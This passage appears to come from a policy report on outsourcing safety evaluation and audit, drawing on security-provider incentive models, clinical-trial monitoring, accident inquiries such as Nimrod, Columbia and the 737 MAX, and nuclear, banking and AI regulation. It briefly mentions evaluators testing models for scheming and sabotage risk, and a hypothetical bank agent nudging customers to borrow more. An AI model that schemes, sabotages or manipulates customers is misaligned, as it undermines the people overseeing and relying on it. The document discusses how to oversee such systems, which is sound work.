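Employees already work inside the developer's security barriers and can follow a problem until someone fixes it. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and an auditor recruited from the safety team may end up auditing controls they helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and compare the developer with other clients. But it needs secrets that the developer may be unwilling to share with any outsider, and it may also want to sell the developer consulting or software.

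Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit, usually called a chief audit executive, who reports to the board and directs outside specialists. The head of audit can reserve the most sensitive evidence for employees and give the specialists checked answers to work from. METR worked in a similar way when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, relying mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions without inspecting most of the underlying evidence. This protects secrets, but the outsiders' conclusions then depend on how well the insiders understand their own systems.

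The head of audit also has to judge what the specialists deliver, and this will be hardest for audits of the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues expect those audits to need the scarcest experts and to go out of date fastest, because people invent new attacks. Audits of access controls or incident response can draw on ordinary IT skills. A developer will therefore be most tempted to buy model audits, which its own auditors are least able to assess. Major releases come roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would also miss about two models in three.

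Monzo moved from outsourced to largely in-house audit between 2018 and 2024, which suggests that a company can start by outsourcing and still build the skill later. But internal audit dates back to the 1930s and has formal methods, so Monzo could hire auditors with years of experience elsewhere. A bank that wanted to bring the red-teaming of AI agents in-house would find hardly anyone with that much experience.

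### Who should look for breaches

Many companies pay a managed security service provider to protect their networks. The provider tries to keep attackers out (prevention) and to notice the ones who get in (detection). Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, modeled whether one provider should do both. They assume neither the client nor the provider can be sure whether a breach has happened. A provider with both jobs then has a strong reason not to look for breaches, because any breach it finds shows that its own prevention failed.

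Suppose a vendor both filters attacks on a bank's AI agent and monitors the agent for breaches, and one attack has got through. Suppose also that if the vendor doesn't look for it, there is a 30% chance that the bank or a customer will discover it anyway.

| Fine for a breach | Cost to the vendor if it finds and reports the breach | Expected cost if it doesn't look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 in all cases | $500,000 | $150,000 |
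| $500,000, or $100,000 if the vendor reports it | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| $750,000, or $200,000 if the vendor reports it | $200,000 | $225,000 |

Under the first contract, the vendor is better off not looking. The second makes it worth looking, but a breach now costs the vendor only $100,000 instead of $150,000, so it has less reason to prevent one. The third contract gives the vendor more reason to do both jobs than the first. (The example leaves out the cost of searching, which would call for a larger discount.)

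The third contract still depends on the bank, because it works only while a breach that the vendor ignores has more than about a 27% chance of being discovered. If the bank's employees stop reading conversations and that chance falls to 10%, ignoring a breach costs the vendor an expected $75,000, and the vendor is again better off not looking.

The bank could instead hire a separate provider for detection, which would have no failure of its own to hide. Cezar and colleagues show that this can be worse than using one provider. One reason is that prevention and detection help each other, since people who built a filter know where it is weak. Another is that separate providers have interests that differ from the client's. The researchers propose a new contract that they find better than both arrangements in several respects. A 2010 version of the research, in G5 Cybersecurity's *Want Better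 Security?*, included a contract that fines the provider for a breach but rewards it if it is the one to reveal the breach.

Bringing the work in-house would not remove the conflict, since an employee who designed the filter may not want to find flaws in it either.

Clients can also fail to act on a provider's warnings. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2021) describes research by its professors Kai-Lung Hui and Ping Fan Ke, who think providers should not bear the full cost of a breach because the quality of the service also depends on the client's effort. HKUST gives the example of the retailer Target, which did not act when its outside provider, FireEye, warned it of a breach. The breach exposed information on more than 100 million customers and cost Target $148 million.

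Few studies measure how outsourced security compares with in-house security. Rice Business, summarizing a 2015 study by Sen and Borle, reports that outsourcing can make a company's data more vulnerable. This could partly reflect selection, since companies that have already had security trouble may be the ones that hire a provider.

There is better evidence that providers differ. MITRE (2024), an American nonprofit, tested 11 of them against imitations of a Chinese hacking group and a ransomware gang. According to Bitdefender, which took part, it sent 81 alerts and emails during the test, while its competitors averaged 530 and some sent more than 1,600. If each message took two minutes to read, a client would need under three hours for Bitdefender's and more than 50 for 1,600. A provider can also send few alerts because it misses attacks, but Bitdefender says it reported over 95% of the attackers'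 steps. Bitdefender chose which results to highlight, and the test had no in-house team for comparison.

Clients trust in-house security more than outside providers. BetaNews' *Organizations lack confidence in managed security solutions* reports a survey by MITRE's technology foundation and Cybersecurity Insiders in which 47% of respondents were not confident in their providers' technology or people, while 78% were confident in their in-house security. But people tend to think well of their own colleagues, and nobody checked whether the confidence was justified.

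### Clinical trials

*Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (Azoulay, 2004) is the closest study of which checking work companies choose to outsource. Drug companies test new drugs on patients at many hospitals and clinics. Clinical monitors oversee these sites and compare the reported data with patients' records. A company can use its own monitors or pay a contract research organization. The share of trials outsourced rose from 7.7% in 1995 to 22.9% in 1999.

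Azoulay divides monitors' work into two kinds. Data production means handling information in existing categories, such as checking that a form matches a patient's chart. Knowledge production means coming up with new categories, hypotheses and explanations. For example, in one trial of a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, patients were enrolling very slowly, and the monitors noticed that private clinics lagged far behind university hospitals. Patients needed a lung biopsy to qualify, and the monitors worked out that the clinics were slower because they had to send biopsies to an outside laboratory, which took days. The company replaced the biopsy with a special X-ray, and enrollment sped up.

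Azoulay could not measure how much knowledge a trial required, so he used the share of its sites at academic medical centers as a proxy. He argues that companies choose academics when they hope to learn something unexpected and commercial clinics when they mainly want careful records. Across 6,826 trials by 53 companies, academic centers made up 65% of the sites in trials that companies ran themselves and 45% in outsourced ones. With other differences held constant, the chance of outsourcing fell from 17.3% to 14.0% as the academic share rose from 61% to 100%. The pattern held even among trials of the same drug by the same company, so it is unlikely to be explained by some companies preferring both academic sites and in-house trials.

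Interviews with six drug and biotechnology companies and seven contractors suggested a reason. Contractors based bonuses and promotions largely on things they could count, such as forms checked, the distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Their monitors worked for several clients at once, while a drug company's own monitors often followed one drug from trial to trial. A manager who oversaw contractors complained that their monitors were less likely to notice what was happening at the sites: "Anything beyond the contract you do not get." Clients also reported that contractors promised experienced teams and then sent beginners.

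Azoulay studied what companies chose and did not measure whether outsourced trials went worse. The effect is modest, and the data leave out trials in which the contractor also recruited the doctors. But drug companies run many trials and see how each one ends, so their choices probably reflect some experience.

### Benchmark runs and red-teaming

Running the bank's 400 test questions looks like data production, because the categories already exist and the bank can check a supplier's work by repeating 40 of the questions. Azoulay found that ease of checking mattered for clinical trials too. Drug companies audit their data by rechecking records at the sites with the most patients, and they outsourced more when a few sites had most of the patients.

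For open-ended red-teaming, the bank would do better to have an employee work alongside the supplier's attackers than to leave the work entirely to either side. The supplier usually knows the attacks, and the bank knows its own products and customers. Under Azoulay's pattern, the bank should keep this work in-house because it looks more like knowledge production, but a drug company's own monitors know both the drug and how to run a trial.

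AI developers seem to depart from the drug companies' pattern. Gomez and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave Apollo Research limited access to the private reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, so that it could look for scheming, which is among the most open-ended kinds of testing. Cost may be one reason for the difference. A drug company saves a lot of labor by outsourcing its forms, whereas a developer can run a routine benchmark automatically and gains little by paying someone else to do it.

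The two kinds of work also overlap more than they appear to. The monitors who discovered the biopsy problem began with ordinary enrollment figures. Similarly, an employee who reads the agent's answers to the 400 questions might notice that it gets every mortgage fee right but keeps urging customers to borrow more. A supplier paid to count wrong fees would record a perfect score. The bank can outsource the runs and still learn from them if the contract gives it every full answer and an employee reads some of them.

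### Where the fields agree and clash

Companies in all three fields seldom outsource all of this work. Only two of the 53 drug companies Azoulay studied outsourced all their trials, and the median company outsourced about 20% of its activity. TechTarget's *15 benefits of outsourcing your cybersecurity operations* reports that few organizations outsource all their security. Coram and colleagues' results suggest that keeping some of the work in-house is wise, at least for catching theft.

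Findings on giving one supplier two jobs differ by field. Prawitt and colleagues found an advantage in it, while Cezar and colleagues show how it can discourage a provider from looking for breaches. The reason may be whose mistakes the supplier would uncover. An external auditor who also does internal audit work is looking mostly for the client's mistakes, whereas a security provider that looks for breaches is looking for its own. If so, one firm could both red-team the bank's agent and monitor it, but the vendor that built the agent's filters should not be the only party looking for attacks that got past them.

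Security and clinical trials also differ in who does the routine monitoring. TechTarget reports that companies usually keep senior security experts for strategy and leave lower-level monitoring to providers. Drug companies were more likely to use their own monitors where they expected surprises. Both choices can make sense, because network attacks recur across a provider's clients, whereas the biopsy delay was specific to one trial. Much of what could go wrong with the bank's agent is specific to the bank, which is a reason for its own employees to read at least some of the conversations. Employees who never do this may also struggle to become the senior experts who set strategy.

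## What accident inquiries say about outsourced safety judgment

Disaster investigators can find out what happened inside an organization that outsourced, which averages can't show. They can read the minutes, question the people involved and check whether anyone at the buyer opened the supplier's report. Four inquiries have examined organizations that left much of their safety judgment to an outside company: the British defense ministry, NASA, the US aviation regulator and the UK Post Office. The ministry's case is the closest to that of a bank buying a red-team report, because the safety analysis was what the ministry bought.

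### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Most likely, fuel had overflowed during refueling and reached a pipe that carried hot air from the engines.

A safety case is a document that identifies what could go catastrophically wrong with a machine and argues from evidence that the risks are under control. British regulations introduced in 2002 required one for military aircraft. The ministry paid BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, to prepare most of it and hired QinetiQ, a defense research company, as an independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* (2009),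 an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

According to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified," including Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's Nimrod team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, which was hired to check BAE's work, signed them off without reading any. The ministry's team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as tolerable.

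In November 2004, while this work was under way, there was a warning when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what this meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

The ministry still had some ability to judge the work. Anyone could have counted the open hazards, and the team's leader was a qualified aeronautical engineer with a growing reputation in airworthiness (keeping aircraft fit to fly). The Review's chapter on organizational causes, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, concludes that demands for savings and reorganization distracted him. A senior colleague on the team was preoccupied with negotiating contracts with companies to support the plane. Outsourcing can therefore weaken a buyer's judgment even if its experts keep their knowledge, because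 negotiating the contracts may take up their attention.

Higher up, the ministry was losing expertise. It abolished the post of RAF chief engineer in 2000, and between 2002 and 2005 the team's leader reported in turn to a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot. According to the chapter, a view had spread that many posts no longer needed an engineer, partly because industry was doing more of the support work and partly because business skills had come into fashion. This is the Review's most direct evidence that outsourcing erodes competence. But the ministry also lost much of its in-house analysis of maintenance records to staff cuts. Nobody had outsourced that analysis, and the aircraft teams couldn't have afforded to.

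The cuts followed from a target of reducing logistics costs by 20% in five years, which had led to more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives by mid-2002. The chapter lists ten ways the ministry weakened its airworthiness system but notes that their individual effects are hard to separate.

BAE Systems also had a conflict of interest, because a thorough safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire, which its corporate predecessors had introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Cezar and colleagues' model of security providers predicts that a company in that position will not search hard for flaws. The Review emphasizes more strongly a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined," according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems,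 QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) counts outsourcing as one of seven steps that led to the accident. He warns that it can be "corrosive to in-house skills, culture and corporate memory" and tells buyers not to outsource their thinking, though he doesn't tell them never to outsource.

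The Nimrod Review recommended that the regulator and the armed services write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) points out that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had any part in the original Nimrod safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. He also cites the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, at which a railway inspector testified that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective."

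The best objection to this recommendation is that the RAF's own airworthiness system also missed the design flaws. The Review describes the 1990s as the high point of that system, with a powerful chief engineer and thorough audits, and all three flaws were in place by then. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody had yet asked for a safety case. Still, a strong in-house team can overlook a danger for years if everyone on it believes the plane is safe.

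### Columbia and NASA's shrinking staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. By then, NASA had handed much of the daily shuttle work to United Space Alliance, a contractor jointly owned by two aerospace companies.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces this arrangement to an advisory committee that in 1995 called the shuttle "mature" and recommended much less NASA oversight. The contract, signed the next year, made the company responsible for safety inspections and for making the shuttle's parts work together, while NASA kept the audits and the decision to launch. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, and it kept 35% of any cost savings.

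José Garcia, a senior engineer at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, had written to President Clinton in 1995 to object. Until then, NASA had used two engineering teams at Kennedy, its own and a contractor's, to check each other's work. Garcia admitted this was expensive but called it the most important reason for the shuttle's success. His argument resembles the case for giving the bank two lists of weaknesses instead of one.

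NASA's own shuttle staff then shrank by more than half.

| NASA center | Shuttle staff in 1993 | Shuttle staff in 2002 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson | 1,330 | 738 | 45% |
| Marshall | 874 | 337 | 61% |
| Kennedy | 1,373 | 615 | 55% |

NASA as a whole lost about 25% of its workforce in the 1990s. The shuttle program lost a much larger share, which suggests that the contract contributed. But Marshall lost the largest share of any center, even though it successfully resisted handing its contracts to United Space Alliance, so budget cuts and a long hiring freeze must explain much of the loss. By early 2000, NASA itself had concluded that the reductions had gone too far.

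One of the contracts Marshall kept was for the external tank, the source of the foam. Another company built the tank under NASA's direct supervision, so the handover to United Space Alliance can't explain why the foam came off.

What happened during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight may be more relevant to outsourced safety judgment. Engineers from NASA and its contractors knew that foam had hit the wing and asked for pictures of the damage from military satellites or telescopes, but shuttle managers turned them down. A contractor's team estimated the damage with a computer tool that had been calibrated on far smaller pieces of debris. The company had recently moved this analysis from California to Texas, and the engineers doing it had little experience with the tool. Managers accepted the reassuring result without asking how uncertain it was. NASA still employed people who recognized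 the danger, but the managers judging the contractor's analysis didn't listen to them.

NASA was also under schedule pressure. SpaceRef describes a screen saver, distributed throughout the agency, that counted down the seconds to a space station launch more than a year away. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight (2003)*, a news article from the day the Board reported, lists politics, budgets, schedule pressure and managerial complacency as causes, but not outsourcing.

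Warwick reported in Flight International that the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, summed up the organizational cause as NASA's loss of its checks and balances. Outsourcing, staff cuts and schedules had all helped remove those checks. The most relevant of the Board's 29 recommendations was to create an engineering authority independent of the shuttle program, which NASA could have done while keeping its contractor.

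Taking the work back would have been hard in any case. In 2001, Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program's manager, thought NASA was unlikely ever to take back the responsibilities it had transferred. He proposed moving another 700 to 900 NASA employees, including the astronauts, to a private company. NASA's position resembled Cohen and Levinthal's lockout, though Dittemore seems to have seen the difficulty of taking the work back as a reason to complete the transfer.

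### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

This was delegation rather than ordinary outsourcing. The FAA authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to confirm that designs meet its rules, and the manufacturer pays their salaries. It's as if the bank's chatbot vendor employed the people who approved the chatbot. The arrangement has advantages, since the manufacturer's engineers know the plane best and the government could hardly hire enough specialists to replace them.

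During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. But the panel attributed this partly to fragmented information from Boeing, so FAA engineers may not have lost any skill and might have recognized the problem if they had seen the whole design.

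In 2015, a Boeing engineer with delegated FAA authority emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, but the concern never reached the FAA. An FAA employee would have had an easier time reporting it.

The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, grouped its findings under five themes: production pressure from competition with Airbus, faulty technical assumptions, concealment by Boeing, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's managers. The committee gave delegation a large share of the blame, but mainly because it created conflicts of interest and gave Boeing influence. A loss of competence at the FAA was not one of the themes.

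The months between the crashes also show that in-house competence is not enough. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency had chosen the right analysis and done it in-house, but its managers did too little in response.

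The international panel recommended that the FAA be more involved in certification and make sure it had enough experienced staff. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf.

### Horizon and the Post Office

The Post Office ran its branches' accounts on Horizon, a computer system that the technology company Fujitsu built and operated. From 1999, Horizon showed money missing from many branches. The Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and more than 900 of them were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting. In 2019, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls.

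The Post Office had no way to check its supplier's answers. If a sub-postmaster blamed the Horizon system, the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for the detailed records, and the contract limited how many requests it could make without paying more. In court it relied on a Fujitsu engineer to vouch for Horizon. The Post Office had never built such a system itself, so nothing suggests that it could once do this work and then forgot how. It resembles a bank that buys a dashboard for monitoring AI agents before anyone on its staff has monitored one.

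The public inquiry has not yet said how much this dependence mattered. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025) describes the volume's 19 recommendations, on matters such as legal advice for claimants. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the five remaining volumes, which cover the system's history, were still some months from publication.

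The first volume concludes that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty, but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). If so, technical ignorance only partly explains the failure. The Post Office was the supposed victim of the thefts, but it also investigated them and often prosecuted them, so admitting a fault in Horizon would have cast doubt on convictions it had secured. A strong in-house software team might have told the Post Office sooner that something was wrong, but managers might not have wanted to hear it.

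In 2012, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to examine sub-postmasters' complaints. The firm found bugs in the Horizon accounting software and criticized how the Post Office investigated shortfalls. The Post Office disputed the findings and ended the firm's contract in 2015.

### The engineers at Morton Thiokol

The best-known case in which a contractor saw the danger is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, which killed seven people. Hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the company.

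On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned in a conference call that the rubber O-rings stiffen in the cold and might not seal the joint. The O-rings had been seriously damaged on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, and the forecast was far colder. The engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, and one said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

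In the Challenger case, NASA had plenty of in-house expertise and used it to argue against a correct warning, which suggests that keeping engineers on staff is not enough to prevent a disaster. Thiokol's position as a supplier also made things worse. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. In-house engineers have bosses to please too, but a supplier can lose the whole account. Thurnherr and colleagues fear that AI evaluators who depend on repeat business will face the same pressure.

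In the Nimrod case, the consulting firm Advantage Technical Consulting told the ministry in December 2002 that responsibilities for safety were unclear and that it urgently needed a senior officer to champion safety. The ministry did not appoint one. Officials had also dismissed an internal warning in 1998, when an RAF team reported that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety. They called the report "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment."

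### Looking only at failures

The participants in the Challenger conference call also made a reasoning mistake that affects the study of accidents in general. They looked only at the earlier flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather, and saw no clear pattern. The commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on just three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below.

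Readers can't tell from accident reports alone whether outsourcing safety analysis makes disasters more likely, because inquiries cover only the programs that failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 programs outsource it and 100 do it in-house, and that disaster strikes 1% of the first group and 3% of the second. There would be nine inquiries into programs that outsourced and three into programs that didn't. Outsourcing would appear in three quarters of the disasters, even though programs that outsourced were a third as likely to have one.

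Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review lists "routine outsourcing" among the faults of military safety cases in general, so many other aircraft must have had outsourced ones. The Review does not compare how many dangers these missed with how many in-house teams would have missed, so it does not show whether outsourcing made safety cases worse. The FAA had also delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary cited this record in January 2020 when it judged the certification system effective.

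Inquiries are also prone to hindsight. Hazard H73 stood out after the fire, but in 2004 it was one entry in a long list. Investigators who know the outcome can also find budget cuts, hurried staff and ignored memos in almost any large organization, including those that have had no accident. Because an inquiry has to make recommendations, it may also emphasize causes that a minister can change.

An inquiry can still establish, without a comparison group, that QinetiQ signed off reports it hadn't read or that NASA's managers turned down a request for pictures. It can therefore show how outsourced judgment fails, but not how often it does.

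A count of the outsourced programs that went well would also be hard to trust, because it would have included the Nimrod until the day of the fire. An audit in February 2004 called the Nimrod team's safety management "comprehensive and robust," and another in September 2005 found most of its safety work adequate.

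## Rules that require organizations to keep their own competence

The Nimrod team passed an audit of its safety work a year before the fire, so a good audit does not prove that a buyer can judge its supplier. Britain's nuclear inspectors examine that ability directly and in detail, and bank supervisors examine it in more general terms. Most of the new rules for AI cover testing and disclosure instead.

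### Nuclear sites and the intelligent customer

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Britain's nuclear sites. The company that holds a license may hire contractors for much of the work but stays legally responsible for safety. Inspectors use ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) to judge whether the company has kept enough expertise to meet that responsibility.

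Core safety capability is the knowledge, experience and resources that a company needs in-house to stay in control of safety at all times. Part of it is being an "intelligent customer" for contracted work, which means being able to recognize when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise the contractor, and review the result before accepting it.

This covers specifying and judging safety work, and the wider core capability covers acting on the results. ONR accepts that a company may not know enough to carry out a contractor's detailed analysis itself. But if contractors write its safety case, its own staff must be able to check the method, data and assumptions, understand the limits of the analysis, and challenge it. They should also be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. Under a similar rule, staff at the bank with the customer-service agent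 would have to explain the red-team firm's report themselves instead of sending the firm to do it.

ONR's position seems to conflict with the first premise of the erosion argument, that people learn to judge safety work by practicing it. A nuclear company can avoid this problem by hiring engineers who did safety analysis in earlier jobs. A bank trying to do the same would find far fewer people who have spent years attacking AI agents.

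ONR prefers the core capability to be made up of direct employees. It also accepts staff on loan from a parent company, if they can't all be called back at once, and "embedded contractors" who work under the company's own procedures and need no more supervision than an employee. It never counts the firm that designed the plant, however long the company has worked with it. The bank's equivalent of the plant designer is the developer whose model runs the agent. An embedded evaluator such as METR would also be a poor fit for a developer's core capability, because an assessor who worked under the developer's procedures would lose much of their independence.

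A company building its first nuclear plant starts out much like the bank, because the designer knows far more about the plant than the company does. ONR allows this but expects the company to plan how it will bring that knowledge in-house, so that its own capability grows and the designer's role shrinks as the plant moves from construction to operation. The company also needs a design authority, a group responsible for keeping the design safe, which ONR expects to act as the intelligent customer for the designer's work. The bank could plan a similar transfer of knowledge when it buys its monitoring dashboard. The vendor's analysts might label the first thousand conversations as acceptable or faulty, and bank employees the next thousand, with the vendor correcting their mistakes.

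Condition 36 of every site license requires adequate staff and money, and control over any reorganization that could affect safety. A company that wants to contract out a major part of its technical work therefore has to assess how its core capability might decline over time and share the assessment with ONR. It also has to look for weak points, such as a contractor that nobody could replace or a kind of report that only one employee can judge. ONR treats such dependence as a danger to the plant, while economists treat it mainly as a cost when the contract is renewed. Commercial considerations may influence whether the company does the work in-house or contracts it out, but they may not override safety.

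To test all this, inspectors pick some of the contracted work and have the company explain how it knew it needed outside help, where the specification came from, why it chose this contractor, and how it decided the result was good enough. They also check whether the company has noticed poor work by its contractors and acted on it.

The project manager who bought three weeks of red-teaming because the launch required a report would do badly in such an interview. The manager could show a signed contract and a list of ten fixed weaknesses, but could not explain why three weeks was enough, which attacks the firm left out, or what finding would have delayed the launch.

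A well-prepared employee can explain last year's contract in an interview and still miss a mistake in next year's report. Inspectors could test for this by giving staff a report with planted errors, but ONR does not list this among its checks. The interviews depend on inspectors who know the field well enough to recognize a bad answer. An AI regulator that wanted to copy ONR would have to compete with developers for such people.

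When a company falls short, ONR (2019) tells inspectors to match their response to the size of the risk and the seriousness of the breach. Breaking a license condition is a criminal offense, so the response can go as far as prosecution.

### Banks and the "empty shell"

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines for banks and their supervisors in the EU. Its outsourcing guidelines took effect on September 30, 2019. According to HSF Kramer's *Time to mobilise EBA finalises guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* (2019), banks and supervisors "must make every effort to comply," with allowance for a firm's size and complexity. EBA holds a bank's management responsible for all of the bank's activities, including outsourced ones, and expects the bank to keep enough resources to oversee them. Outsourcing must not turn a bank into an "empty shell" that lacks the substance to keep its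 authorization.

That ban sets a low minimum. A bank with 3,000 employees is not an empty shell, even if none of them can judge a red-team report. The duty to keep enough resources for overseeing outsourced work is more useful, because a supervisor could ask who at the bank oversees the red-team firm and what that person knows about AI agents. But the duty is much vaguer than ONR's list of questions, and a bank could probably meet it by naming a contract manager.

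EBA is replacing these guidelines. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) reports that EBA published the final version of the new guidelines on September 18, 2026. EBA's *Draft consultation paper on the guidelines on sound management of third-party risk* (2025) kept the ban on empty shells. The new guidelines cover nearly all services from outside suppliers, not just outsourcing, but they exclude information and communication technology, which falls under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They have no effective date yet, and the 2019 guidelines apply until they take effect. Banks will then have two years to adapt existing contracts for critical or important functions.

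The bank's monitoring dashboard would almost certainly fall under DORA, which has applied since January 2025. Three weeks of human red-teaming is harder to classify, and Morrison Foerster expects trouble with services that mix technology and other work.

DORA, a binding law, requires a bank's directors to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date. It also requires many larger institutions to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. The most important banks in the euro area may use only outside testers, so the law itself makes them outsource this testing for the sake of independence. The detailed rules partly make up for this by requiring the testers and the bank's defenders to go through the attack again together afterward. The defenders can then learn attacks they would not have invented, which is the kind of practice that outsourcing usually takes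 away.

### Credit ratings

Finance also has a rule about relying on someone else's judgment. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks bought complicated mortgage securities largely because rating agencies had rated them highly. In 2010, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published principles for reducing this reliance. Under these principles, banks should be able to assess the creditworthiness of what they buy and should satisfy their supervisors that they can. They may still use ratings, but not "mechanistically."

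Replacing "ratings" with "red-team reports" would make this close to a rule for AI, so its limited success is discouraging. When the Board reviewed progress in 2014, it found that authorities had removed many references to ratings from laws and regulations, though unevenly across countries. They had made less progress in getting firms to build their own ability to assess credit, which takes analysts and years of work rather than a few lines of legal text.

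The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, later agreed on a compromise. Its 2017 capital standards allow countries to let banks use ratings to calculate how much capital they need, but a bank must also do its own research on the borrower. If the research suggests more risk than the rating does, the bank must treat the loan as riskier. It may not use its research to hold less capital than the rating requires.

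The bank with the AI agent could adopt the same rule. Its employees could delay a launch after a clean red-team report if they had seen something worrying, but they couldn't overrule a serious finding to launch on time. One drawback is that a project manager in a hurry would have a reason to keep those employees from examining the agent closely, since their work could only delay the launch.

### AI rules in Europe and California

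The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the AI rule that deals most fully with a developer's own staff. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test such a model in addition to their own evaluations, unless the model is as safe as another already assessed or the developer has searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

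The words "in addition" mean that the outside evaluation checks the developer's own work and does not replace it. The Code also calls for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology, and that have enough time, computing power and access to the model. A developer that hired outsiders for all its biosecurity testing would have trouble showing that it followed the Code.

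Gomez and colleagues explain that the Code's eighth commitment requires a developer to decide who is responsible for checking that it identifies and controls its largest risks properly, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The Code leaves open whether employees or an outside firm do this checking, so the board could receive an outsider's opinion of the safety team's work without anyone inside being able to evaluate that opinion.

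Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority." This is the plainest demand for in-house competence in any of these AI rules, though the Act does not describe how to test that competence. The requirement applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which generally include a system that decides whether a person is creditworthy but probably not an agent that answers questions about fees.

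The deployer must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use." The supplier writes those instructions, so they are unlikely to describe a failure it didn't anticipate. An employee who followed them perfectly could still overlook the agent's advice to widowed customers. Under the Act, banks fulfill this monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law, which their ordinary supervisors oversee. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

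California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish how they approach a list of safety practices, including "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks." When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. A developer could disclose that one outside firm had done all its testing for catastrophic risk, and the disclosure would be complete.

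### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and enough power for the staff who oversee these controls. They also promised outside assessments and a board committee to review reports on the controls.

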